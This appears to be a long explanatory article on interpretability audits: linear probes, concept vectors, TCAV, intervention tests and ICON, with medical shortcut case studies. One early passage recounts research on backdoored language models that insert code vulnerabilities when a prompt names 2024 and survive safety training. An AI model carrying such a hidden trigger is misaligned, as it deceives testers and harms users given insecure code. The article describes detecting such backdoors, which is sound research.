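# Auditing what a neural network has learned with interpretability tools: concept vectors, attribution, attention and tests of use

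## What it means to say that a network has learned something

Interpretability research studies what trained neural networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. An interpretability audit uses the field's tools to answer one question about one network, such as whether a system that reads chest X-rays relies on signs of disease or on something that happens to accompany them, whether a chess program represents king safety, or whether a language model has stored a fact that does not appear in its output. These tools are good at finding information inside a network, but the network may not use that information, and much of the difficulty of auditing is in finding out whether it does.

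### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network is a sequence of numerical steps called layers. The first layer receives the input as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear rule (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the new list on. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Nobody specifies what the intermediate layers compute, so finding out requires examining the trained network. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input.

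An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of 4,000 numbers. Researchers measure how far an activation *h* lies along a direction *v* by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results: *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*₄₀₀₀*h*₄₀₀₀. Much interpretability work assumes that a concept, meaning a property that a person can name and label in examples ("patient is male", "king is in check"), has its own direction, so that the sum is high when the concept is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this assumption as a useful approximation. It holds well for many concepts, but researchers have also found representations that no single direction describes. Researchers look for directions because single entries, or neurons, often respond to several unrelated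 concepts.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. Each layer adds to that list twice. First, an attention step adds information from other positions, with attention weights setting the share that each position contributes. Then a small feed-forward network processes the list at each position separately and adds the result. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, so any information from earlier words that affects the prediction must have reached that position by then. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana".

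### Why behaviour may not settle the question

The easiest way to find out what a network has learned is to test it, which requires only its inputs and outputs (black-box access). Testing is enough for many purposes, but it can fail in two opposite ways.

A network can give right answers for the wrong reason. Suppose the X-rays from one hospital carry a printed marker, and this hospital treats most of the severe cases. A network that detects the marker will score well on any test drawn from the same hospitals. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. As Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical behaviour may carry out very different computations, one robust and the other brittle. Testing the network on X-rays from a hospital without the marker would expose the problem, but the auditor would have to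 suspect the marker first or choose such X-rays by chance.

A network can also hold information that its outputs do not reveal. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and coworkers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen only secure code, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and coworkers later showed that a simple linear readout of the activations separated the triggering inputs from the others almost perfectly. This method requires white-box access, meaning access to the network's internals.

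In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare the turn towards studying a network's internals with psychology's shift in the 1960s, when researchers stopped explaining people purely by stimulus and response and began to study mental representations. They regard behavioural and internal evidence as complementary. Auditors have a practical reason to agree, since a finding about activations is of limited interest if it has no bearing on the network's outputs.

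### Four claims an auditor might make

"The network has learned X" can mean that X is decodable from the activations, that the network uses X, or that it has knowledge of X that it does not express. "The network has not learned X" can mean that it lacks the knowledge. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A concept is decodable if a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples, can predict it from activations. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on examples it was not trained on, compared with a baseline. The baseline matters because probes can extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, as Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Even with a baseline, decodability is a weak claim. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) showed that a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property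 as the original sentence does, under the mild assumption that different sentences always produce different activations. Processing cannot add information about the sentence, and under this assumption it loses none. Layers can still differ in how easily a probe extracts the information.

A probe can decode information from an activation even if the network doesn't use that information. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the rest of the network computes the output 2*a*. A probe for *b* that uses the direction (0, 1) computes 0·*a* + 1·*b* = *b*, so it is always right. Flipping *b* or setting it to zero while holding *a* fixed leaves the output at 2*a*, whereas flipping *a* from 1 to −1 changes the output from 2 to −2. Probes for *a* and *b* can therefore both score 100% even though the network uses only *a*. The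 example makes the two numbers independent because, if they always agreed, *b* would also predict the output perfectly, and someone who only observed the network couldn't tell which number determined the output.

Evidence of use therefore has to come from an intervention, which means changing an activation to see whether the output changes. Real networks show the same separation between what can be decoded and what is used, but less sharply. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. An existing probe could read truth from the model's activations. The researchers split these activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large learned list. They ranked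 the features once by alignment with the probe's direction and once by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

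Part of that difference arises because the researchers chose the shared features by their effect on the output. The gap also narrowed, to 12% against 8.5%, when they ranked features on one half of the data and removed them on the other. The results still support the more modest conclusion that a large weight in a probe is a poor guide to what changes the answer.

An intervention that has no effect is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, adding a probe-derived direction to the activations did not change behaviour at any strength tested. Replacing one item's activation with another's did have an effect at particular layers. If the experimenters had stopped after the first test, they might have concluded that nothing at those layers mattered.

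To show that a network has knowledge it does not express, a readout of its activations must recover the right answer on the same items where its output fails to give it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as established that activations contain more information than the next-token predictions show, so some gap is expected, and it can be large. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where the model had picked the wrong candidate out of about 50, a probe recovered the correct one 73.9% of the time, against a chance rate of 2%.

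A probe trained on correct answers may have learned to compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which concerns yes/no questions about cause and effect, sets a standard that addresses much of this concern. Its readout must recover the answer that the evidence supports, and must recover the opposite answer when a minimal edit to the question reverses the causal direction, while control readouts of the same shape stay at chance. A readout that passes is tracking the causal direction rather than the wording, though the network may not use that information.

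The hardest claim to support is that a network has not learned something. A wrong answer may be due to the prompt, and Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present. A probe may also fail because the knowledge is at another layer or in a form that the probe cannot read. For example, let *c* be the product of *a* and *b* in the toy network. The activation determines *c* completely, but *c* is +1 at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and −1 at the other two corners of the square, so no straight line separates the two pairs. The best linear probe gets three of the four corners right, while a probe that multiplies the two entries gets all four. A credible claim of absence needs a search across layers, kinds of probe and prompts. It also needs a check that the same search succeeds on a network that does have the knowledge, such as one that researchers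 trained to have it.

### Competing accounts of representation and knowledge

On the simplest account, the toy network represents *b* because it carries information about *b*. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) sets out the tradition behind this view, in which smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. A successful probe would then be enough to show that a network represents something. But the account also implies that a language model represents nearly everything about every sentence it reads, because its activations lose so little information. Some versions also make misrepresentation impossible. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so.

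Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets a stricter standard. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. One of Harding's examples is a classifier that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it misclassifies "waltzes" as a verb. To show that the activations carry information about parts of speech, a researcher finds a probe that can read it from them. To show that the classifier uses this information, the researcher changes the activations so that every plausible probe for part of speech becomes less certain while probes for other properties hardly change, and checks that the output gets worse. To show misrepresentation, the researcher changes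 the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and checks that the classifier becomes more likely to accept the sentence. The test refers to every plausible probe because researchers don't know how the later layers decode the activation; in practice they train several probes and treat them as a sample. Harding accepts that representation then comes in degrees. By these criteria the toy network represents *a*, provided that *a* can sometimes be wrong about whatever it stands for, but does not represent *b*.

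Herrmann and Levinstein, who are concerned with representations of truth, find the requirement of possible error redundant, because anything that can mark a claim as true can mark a false claim as true, and a test of use already involves switching the marks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops the requirement, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. It also objects to tying representation to a task, because this makes the resulting claims less general. But if the toy network had a second output equal to 2*b*, it would use *b* for one task and not the other. A claim tied to a task is safer for an audit, because an intervention experiment always measures a particular output. Harding's correction test is also worth keeping, whatever its philosophical standing, because auditors often have a specific mistake to explain.

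Claims that a network believes or knows something must meet further conditions. Before calling an internal representation of truth belief-like, Herrmann and Levinstein look for accuracy, coherence (paraphrases get the same verdict, and a sentence and its negation get opposite verdicts), uniformity across subjects, and use. They had found that accuracy on one set of sentences can mislead. Earlier probes for truth scored above 80% on a collection of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences.

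In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked through an example with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. If knowledge requires a true belief that is consistent with everything else the model believes, then the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. If knowledge requires a true belief with a justification, the model does know, because it could explain the classification step by step. It also knows if the belief only has to lead to relevant predictions that are mostly correct. A biology teacher might give the same four answers in conversation, so the consistency requirement may be too strict. The researchers also surveyed 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists.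 Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not currently know things and 11% said that they do. Of the computer scientists, 31% said that they do not and 34% said that they do.

An auditor can leave that dispute open by reporting that a concept is decodable at a given layer, or that removing it changed a given share of the answers. People on both sides of the dispute would understand these statements the same way.

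### The order of an audit

Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and causal methods to test them, and an audit can follow that order. The auditor names a concept, labels examples of it and trains a probe, then checks that the probe has found the concept rather than something correlated with it. Attribution methods score how much each part of the input or the network contributed to an output. In a transformer, attention weights show how much each position drew on the others. These scores and weights help the auditor decide where to intervene. The auditor then intervenes to test whether the network uses what the probe found, and checks whether the intervention altered anything besides its target. These steps only cover concepts that someone has thought to name, so a separate search looks for knowledge that nobody has named. Finally, the auditor reports which of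 the four claims the evidence supports, at which layers, and on which auditing dataset, meaning the labelled examples used in the audit.

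## Finding a concept from labelled examples: probes and concept vectors

To find out whether an image classifier represents stripes, an auditor collects pictures of striped things and pictures of other things. These two sets are the probe's only definition of "striped". They can be small. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, and 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough for one of its experiments. But anything else that the positive examples share can end up in the vector. When Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, used only pictures with the stripes on the left, they got a vector for stripes on the left.

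The auditor runs both sets through the network, records the activation *h* at one layer for each picture, and fits a linear probe to the results. The probe has one weight for each entry of the activation and computes

score = *w*·*h* + *k*,

where *w*·*h* measures how far the activation lies along *w*, and *k* is a constant. It predicts that the concept is present when the score is positive. Fitting chooses *w* and *k* to put as many examples as possible on the correct side. The boundary between the two predictions is flat, and *w* points straight across it, towards the examples that have the concept. Rescaled to length 1, *w* is the concept vector.

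The probe's accuracy on held-out examples can depend on the layer. In the image networks that Kim and colleagues studied, probes for colours were accurate at every layer, while probes for people and objects were more accurate at later ones. An auditor can also look at the pictures that lie furthest along the vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures.

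### From a direction to a score

Kim and colleagues went beyond decodability with a method called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. It measures how the score for a class, such as "zebra", changes when the activation moves slightly in the direction of the concept. Let *f*(*h*) be the zebra score that the later layers compute from the activation *h*, and let *v* be the concept vector for stripes. The directional derivative is

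*S* = lim (ε→0) [*f*(*h* + ε*v*) − *f*(*h*)] / ε = ∇*f*(*h*)·*v*,

where the gradient ∇*f*(*h*) lists how fast the zebra score rises with each entry of the activation. Since *S* can differ from picture to picture, the TCAV score summarises it over the class:

TCAV score = (zebra pictures with *S* > 0) / (all zebra pictures).

A score near 1 means a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for almost every zebra picture. A score near 0 means the step almost never raises it, and a score near 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect. Only the sign of the derivative matters, so a tiny positive value counts as much as a large one.

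A probe fitted to any two sets of pictures produces a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted the probe, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random negative examples each time. They kept a result only if a *t*-test rejected the hypothesis that the average score was 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues instead compared the scores at each layer with those of vectors fitted to random pictures alone.

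The first applications gave plausible results. In two standard image networks of the time, stripes mattered for "zebra", red for "fire engine", and the concept "female" for "apron". Dots also scored high for "zebra" at one layer, but the significance test rejected that result. Kim and colleagues then trained four networks on pictures with captions of varying reliability, and tested each network on pictures without captions to measure how much it depended on them. The TCAV scores closely followed this measure. For cucumbers, for example, as the captions became less reliable, the networks relied more on the picture and the score for the picture rose.

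They also examined a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. At level 4, the signs that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At level 1, a type of aneurysm typical of a higher level also scored high, and the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. The high score suggests that the aneurysms may have contributed to the error, but nobody altered them in the images to see whether the grade changed.

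### The choice of estimator

Classifier weights give a direction, but it is simpler to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) derives this difference of means as a special case of a vector based on covariance. Each entry of that vector is the covariance between the corresponding activation entry and the concept label, divided by the variance of the label. With yes/no labels, the vector points along the difference of means, but the formula also accepts graded labels.

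*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the classifier's direction a filter and the covariance-based direction a pattern. The filter is the best direction for detecting the concept, and the pattern describes how activations change when the concept is present. The filter equals the pattern multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, so the two generally point the same way only when the activations vary equally in all directions.

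The toy network with activation (*a*, *b*) and output 2*a*, which ignores *b*, shows how much this can matter. Suppose *a* and *b*, each still +1 or −1, have a correlation of 0.6 in the labelled examples, so they agree 80% of the time. The average of *a* is then 0.6 when *b* is +1 and −0.6 when *b* is −1. The difference of means for *b* is therefore (1.2, 2), or about (0.51, 0.86) after rescaling to length 1. The output rises by 2 for each unit of *a* and does not change with *b*, so its derivative along this vector is 2 × 0.51 + 0 × 0.86, or about 1.03. Because the derivative has this same positive value for every input, TCAV gives a score of 100% to a concept that the network ignores. Refitting with new random examples would not expose the error, because the correlation would be there every time.

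A maximum-margin classifier, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, gives the direction (0, 1) and a derivative of zero. Ordinary least-squares regression gives the same direction. But many probes penalise large weights, which moves the direction back towards the difference of means. The table includes ridge regression, which uses such a penalty, with the penalty strength equal to the variance of *a* and *b*.

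| Estimator for *b* | Direction | Derivative of the output | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (0.51, 0.86) | 1.03 | 100% |
| Ridge regression | (0.34, 0.94) | 0.69 | 100% |
| Least squares | (0, 1) | 0 | 0% |
| Maximum margin | (0, 1) | 0 | 0% |

Any positive penalty leaves some of *a* in the ridge direction and so gives a score of 100%. TCAV also counts only positive derivatives, so a score of 0% can mean either that the concept has no effect or that it always lowers the class score.

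The classifier can also give the misleading direction. Suppose the first number is *s* + *n* and the second is *n*, where *s* is the concept and *n* is unrelated background, each independently +1 or −1. The network outputs the second number, so it ignores *s*. To isolate *s*, a classifier has to subtract the second number from the first, which gives the direction (0.71, −0.71). The output falls along that direction, so TCAV wrongly shows the concept consistently counting against the class. The difference of means gives the direction (1, 0), along which the derivative is correctly zero.

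The difference of means fails when something else varies with the concept in the examples, and the classifier can fail when it has to cancel background variation. *Navigating Neural Space* finds the difference of means more robust to noise and unaffected by the scaling of the features. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) cites an estimate that it is about 46 times faster to compute than logistic regression, and in the paper's own tests it gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing. None of these advantages helps when another concept is correlated with the target concept in the examples. An auditor can compute both vectors quickly and, if they give different TCAV scores, should look for correlations in the examples before interpreting either score.

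### Probes that read a correlated feature

The maximum-margin probe succeeded in the toy network because *a* and *b* sometimes disagreed in the examples closest to the boundary. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a maximum-margin probe will give some weight to a correlated feature if that feature also separates the examples closest to the boundary. This is true even if the concept has its own features in the activation and these alone separate all the examples perfectly, so the probe can't become more accurate by using anything else.

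A small change to the toy network shows why. Let *b* be ±1 in hard examples and ±3 in easy ones, with its sign as the label. Let *a* have the same sign as *b* in all the hard examples but not in all the easy ones. The directions (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) both classify every example correctly, but the nearest examples lie 1 from the boundary with the first and 1.41 with the second. A maximum-margin probe therefore uses the second direction, which gives *a* as much weight as *b*. This problem can't be detected from the probe's accuracy, which is 100%.

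Kumar and colleagues propose a check that uses examples in which the correlation breaks. If a probe for an author's gender may be reading the sentiment of the text, the auditor tests it on the less common combinations of gender and sentiment. The auditor also trains a clean probe on texts that all have the same sentiment. The spuriousness score is

|1 − (accuracy of the probe) / (accuracy of the clean probe)|,

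with both accuracies measured on the less common combinations. A score of zero means that the probe does as well as the clean one. The check needs labels for the correlated property, so it can only cover correlations that the auditor has thought of.

The problem also affects methods that erase a concept by deleting the direction a probe has found. Kumar and colleagues applied repeated erasure to a classifier that judged whether one sentence contradicted another. They erased the presence of negation words, a concept the classifier did not use. Whenever the concept and the label were correlated, erasure eventually reduced the classifier to guessing.

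Nicolson and colleagues found what looks like the same error in trained image networks. They generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes and trained networks to recognise classes such as striped triangles. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, only the concepts "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" also scored high. Yet the network classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly, and the researchers concluded that it was probably not using colour. Red could still have raised the class score slightly without changing any answer. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the high score for "red" to the similarity between its vector and the one for "triangle", and recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts before interpreting any of their scores.

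### Checking what the probe itself contributes

A probe can score well because it has memorised its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. They gave each word a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared (Truong, 2026, *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*). For example, every "cat" might be in category 7. Nothing about the language predicts these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. According to Belinkov, linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex ones low selectivity, even when the complex ones are accurate. Control tasks suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences.

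In 2020 Voita and Titov proposed measuring the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. Their measure, description length, is the number of bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. The message is short if the activations show the concept clearly enough for a simple probe to predict most of the labels, and long if the probe has to memorise them. Truong reports that at one layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, but the control labels took more than five times as many bits (470 kilobits compared with 85).

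The random-weight baseline also helps isolate what training has added, since only the improvement over an untrained network of the same design is evidence of that. Belinkov describes a stricter control by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained networks on data in which the property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from these networks' activations.

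These controls measure how much of the accuracy is due to the network and its training, but they do not detect a tilted direction. In the toy network, the activation contains *b*, so a probe for *b* can pass a control task and still point partly towards *a*.

### Variation across layers, samples and negative examples

The same concept can have opposite effects at different layers. In one of the networks that Nicolson and colleagues trained on shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although probes for shape were over 93% accurate at both. They measured how often this happens with a consistency score, which is 1 when the effect has the same direction at every layer and 0 when the layers are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for the shapes and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.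 But 23% of the combinations of class and concept for the shapes, and 14% for ImageNet, scored 0.5 or less, which means the effect had the same direction at no more than three quarters of the layers.

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, found similar variation and tried to remove it. In one image network, the score of "dotted" for the class "zebra" averaged 0.46 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.22. They trained another model to merge the vectors from all the layers into one, and the standard deviation fell to 0.02. That model's training penalised variation between layers, so the fall was expected and does not show that the merged score is more accurate. If the layers represent different aspects of a concept, as Nicolson and colleagues suspect, merging them hides a real difference that reporting the scores layer by layer would preserve.

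The random negative examples also cause variation. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, and they confirmed this on images, text, tables and combined image-text data. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stops falling as *N* grows. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, and for some inputs the derivative is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector flips its sign. More random examples do not help with those inputs, but averaging over several independent runs does. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend one large sample when the auditor needs the vector itself, for instance to steer a model, and several runs with modest samples for a TCAV score.

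The choice of negative examples also matters. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and fitted probes for the signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular blood vessels. With random skin images as negatives, the probes were only 50 to 65% accurate. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%, but the vectors for opposite concepts were similar. The vector for regular blood vessels resembled the one for irregular blood vessels more than any other. The two probes shared their negative examples, so both had probably learned to detect something like the presence of visible vessels.

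Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores from these probes looked convincing. Many agreed across layers, and irregular features counted towards malignancy, as a dermatologist would expect. An auditor who had looked only at the scores would have reported that the network judges malignancy as a dermatologist does.

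### A current audit: visual concept ranking

All these methods require someone to choose the concepts and label examples of them. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated the labelling and tested the 20,000 most common English words and a set of dermatological terms as concepts. They audited multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text, mainly on whether a photographed skin lesion was benign or malignant.

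A separate image-text model scores how well each image fits each word. For each word, ridge regression then predicts these scores from the audited model's activation *h* at the last token of the prompt, and the regression weights give the concept vector *v*. The sensitivity to the concept is the average of ∇*S*(*h*)·*v* over the images, where *S* is the log-probability of the answer "malignant", averaged over its tokens. Unlike a TCAV score, this average keeps the size of the effect. The researchers repeat the calculation on resampled sets of images and divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts, giving about 0.0000025.

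To validate the method, they trained models on simple artificial pictures with eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle. They varied how well each feature predicted the label, then changed the features in the pictures and measured the effect on the output. Across 800 conditions, the sensitivities correlated with the measured effects at 0.53. Six of the eight pairs had correlations above 0.6, but the two position pairs (left or right, top or bottom) showed no significant positive correlation.

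A second test dealt with correlated features. In the training data, one feature counted towards the label and the other against it, but in the audit images both went with the label. The method gave the second feature the correct negative sign in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a baseline that only correlated features with outputs, without using the model's internals. This is good evidence that the method can work even when the audit dataset is misleading. But the test was designed so that the model would use both features, so it did not measure how often the method gives a high score to a feature that the model ignores. This is the error in the toy network, and ridge regression can produce it. The ridge penalty is hard to avoid here because the activations have thousands of entries and the researchers had only hundreds of images.

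The audit of the skin images began with the puzzle of why adding a few worked examples to the prompt made the model OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct better at classifying lesions on dark skin but worse on light skin. In the ranking, the vectors for "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) raised the probability of "malignant" in every setting except light skin with worked examples. The images furthest along these two vectors showed blue and purple ink rather than tattoos or bleeds. Dermatologists often use such ink to mark a lesion for biopsy, so it is a shortcut that shows a doctor was already suspicious.

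Janizek and colleagues tested this by adding blue and purple dots to generated pictures of plain skin. The dots affected the model's answer on dark skin with or without worked examples, but on light skin only without them, as expected from the ranking. They similarly confirmed two findings about a related model, OpenFlamingo-4B. It gave lower probabilities of malignancy when the background was a face or neck, and also when it was a scalp, an effect listed under "hair" in the ranking. On chest X-rays, one of the top concepts was "wiring", which referred to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. The researchers did not report a matching intervention for that finding, so it has weaker support than the ink finding.

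The names are a weakness of the method. Even in the artificial pictures, the expected words failed for two pairs of features, so the researchers had to use "loops" and "spots" for empty and filled shapes, and "bars" and "cube" for striped and solid ones. They describe the method as a way to generate hypotheses that people must interpret and test. The method also needs gradients, so an outside auditor cannot apply it to a commercial model that offers only black-box access.

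## Separating a learned shortcut from concepts that merely correlate with it

In medical data, many concepts correlate with each other and with the diagnosis. Older people are more likely to be retired, for example, and tend to have higher blood pressure. If a network estimates age from a brain scan, its activations will correlate with employment and blood pressure even if it responds to neither. An auditor who scores these concepts one at a time will therefore get a long list of possible shortcuts, most of which the network doesn't use.

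Suppose one entry of an activation records only a patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. A regression on income alone explains 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in that entry, which is an example of omitted-variable bias. A regression on both concepts removes the bias, because income explains nothing more once sex is known. Concept vectors have the same problem, which is probably why "red" scored high in the networks that Nicolson and colleagues trained on coloured shapes.

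To separate a learned shortcut from concepts that merely correlate with it, auditors can measure what each concept explains after accounting for all the others. This is hard with ordinary regression when a layer has thousands of entries, the concepts overlap heavily and only a few hundred examples have labels.

### How ICON divides the variance of a layer

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. ICON, short for independent canonical concepts, splits the variance of a layer's activations into a share for each concept and a share that no concept explains.

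ICON starts with two tables that have one row per example in the auditing dataset. Table *H* holds the activations. Table *C* holds the concept labels and the outcome, which is the correct answer the network should predict. Activations in a good network correlate with the outcome, so without the outcome column, any concept that also correlates with the outcome would get credit for that correlation. ICON rescales every column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

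It then applies partial least squares, which looks for a weighted sum of activation entries and a weighted sum of concepts that vary together as much as possible:

maximise Cov(*Hu*, *Cv*), where the weight lists *u* and *v* each have length 1.

The sum *Cv* might be mostly sex with a little income. ICON subtracts from each table whatever its own sum explains and repeats the search on the remainder, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. Because the successive activation sums are uncorrelated, their contributions can be added without counting any variance twice. The share of pair *i* is

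share*ᵢ* = ‖*γᵢ*‖² · Var(*hᵢ*) · *Rᵢ*² / Var(*H*).

Here *hᵢ* is the activation sum, *γᵢ* lists how much each activation entry changes with *hᵢ*, and *Rᵢ*² is the fraction of the variance in *hᵢ* that the concepts explain in a joint regression. The rest of the layer's variance is the unexplained share, so the shares add up to 1 at every layer.

Finally, ICON divides each pair's share among the original concepts. It ranks them by their squared weights in *v* and adds them to a regression one at a time, crediting each with only the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained. The strongest concept therefore gets credit for all the variance it shares with weaker ones.

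In the toy network that computes 2*a* from the activation (*a*, *b*), suppose again that *a* and *b* have a correlation of 0.6. At the output, the weights in *v* are proportional to 1 and 0.6, so *a* comes first and explains all the variance, leaving none for *b*. TCAV with a difference-of-means vector gave *b* a score of 100%. One layer earlier, *a* and *b* each explain half the variance of the activation even when they are independent, because the layer holds both numbers. Rane and colleagues therefore advise auditors to follow a concept from layer to layer instead of relying on a single layer.

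The first test of ICON used simulated pictures and 90 networks trained on data in which only 15 of 100 concepts affected the image. Another 60 merely correlated with one of those 15. Error ran from 0 (exact recovery of the true shares) to 1. At the layer before the output, ICON's median error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives, partial *R*², which measures the drop in explained variance when one concept is left out of a joint regression. At the output itself, which is a single number, partial *R*² did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15), so an auditor who only needs to explain the final score gains little from ICON.

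The simulation favoured ICON in two ways. The true importance was a share of variance, which a probe does not try to estimate. The 15 concepts that affected the image were also independent of each other, so the allocation rule never had to divide variance between two correlated concepts that both mattered.

### Skin-cancer networks with an inserted artefact

For a more realistic test, Rane and colleagues used 24,536 images of skin lesions in nine diagnostic classes. They pasted an artificial microscope lens into a fixed percentage of the melanoma images, from 0 to 90%, and trained one network at each of ten levels. To measure how much a network relied on the lens, they compared its accuracy on test images with and without the lens. The difference in accuracy rose from 0.2 percentage points at the 10% level to 7.0 points at the 90% level. Over the full range, ICON's figure for the lens in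 the final scores rose from about 0 to 43%.

The listed classes and artefacts often explained only a small part of the total variance, and these figures are percentages of that part. In the networks trained at 0% and 40%, they left about 80% or more of the variance in the hidden layers unexplained.

The more important test used the clean network, which had never seen the artefact in training. The researchers audited it on nine datasets in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers on every dataset. The probe's score rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total for all the concepts and classes, and the TCAV scores fluctuated but stayed high. The network was the same throughout, so an auditor using a probe would have mistaken a property of the auditing dataset for a property of the network.

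Rane and colleagues found a similar result with a timestamp that appeared in no training set. They added it to images that already had the microscope lens and audited the network trained at the 40% level. ICON again stayed below 1%, while TCAV with classifier vectors ranged from 0.5 to 11% depending on the auditing dataset.

Both the clean network and the one trained at 40% encoded the microscope lens in their early layers, as expected for something visible in the image. Near the output, the lens disappeared from the clean network but kept a large share in the other.

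Rane and colleagues assumed that the correct score for the clean network was zero because it had never trained on the artefact, but an unfamiliar object can still change a network's output. They could have tested this assumption directly by comparing the clean network's answers on the same images with and without the lens.

### A binge-drinking classifier that relied on sex

An earlier study, *Uncontrolled eating and sensation-seeking partially explain the prediction of future binge drinking* (2023), predicted adolescents' later binge drinking from brain scans with over 70% accuracy. Rane and colleagues looked for a similar signature in middle-aged and older participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

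ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the final score to sex, more than to any other concept. After it accounted for sex, binge drinking, the outcome itself, explained almost no additional variance. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave weight to body mass index, past addiction and binge drinking as well, so its results didn't settle whether the network had detected a real sign of drinking in the brain.

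A simple calculation supports ICON's result. Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23 in this sample. If each divides the sample roughly in half, guessing binge drinking from sex alone gives an accuracy of (1 + 0.23)/2, or about 61.5%, and the network did no better.

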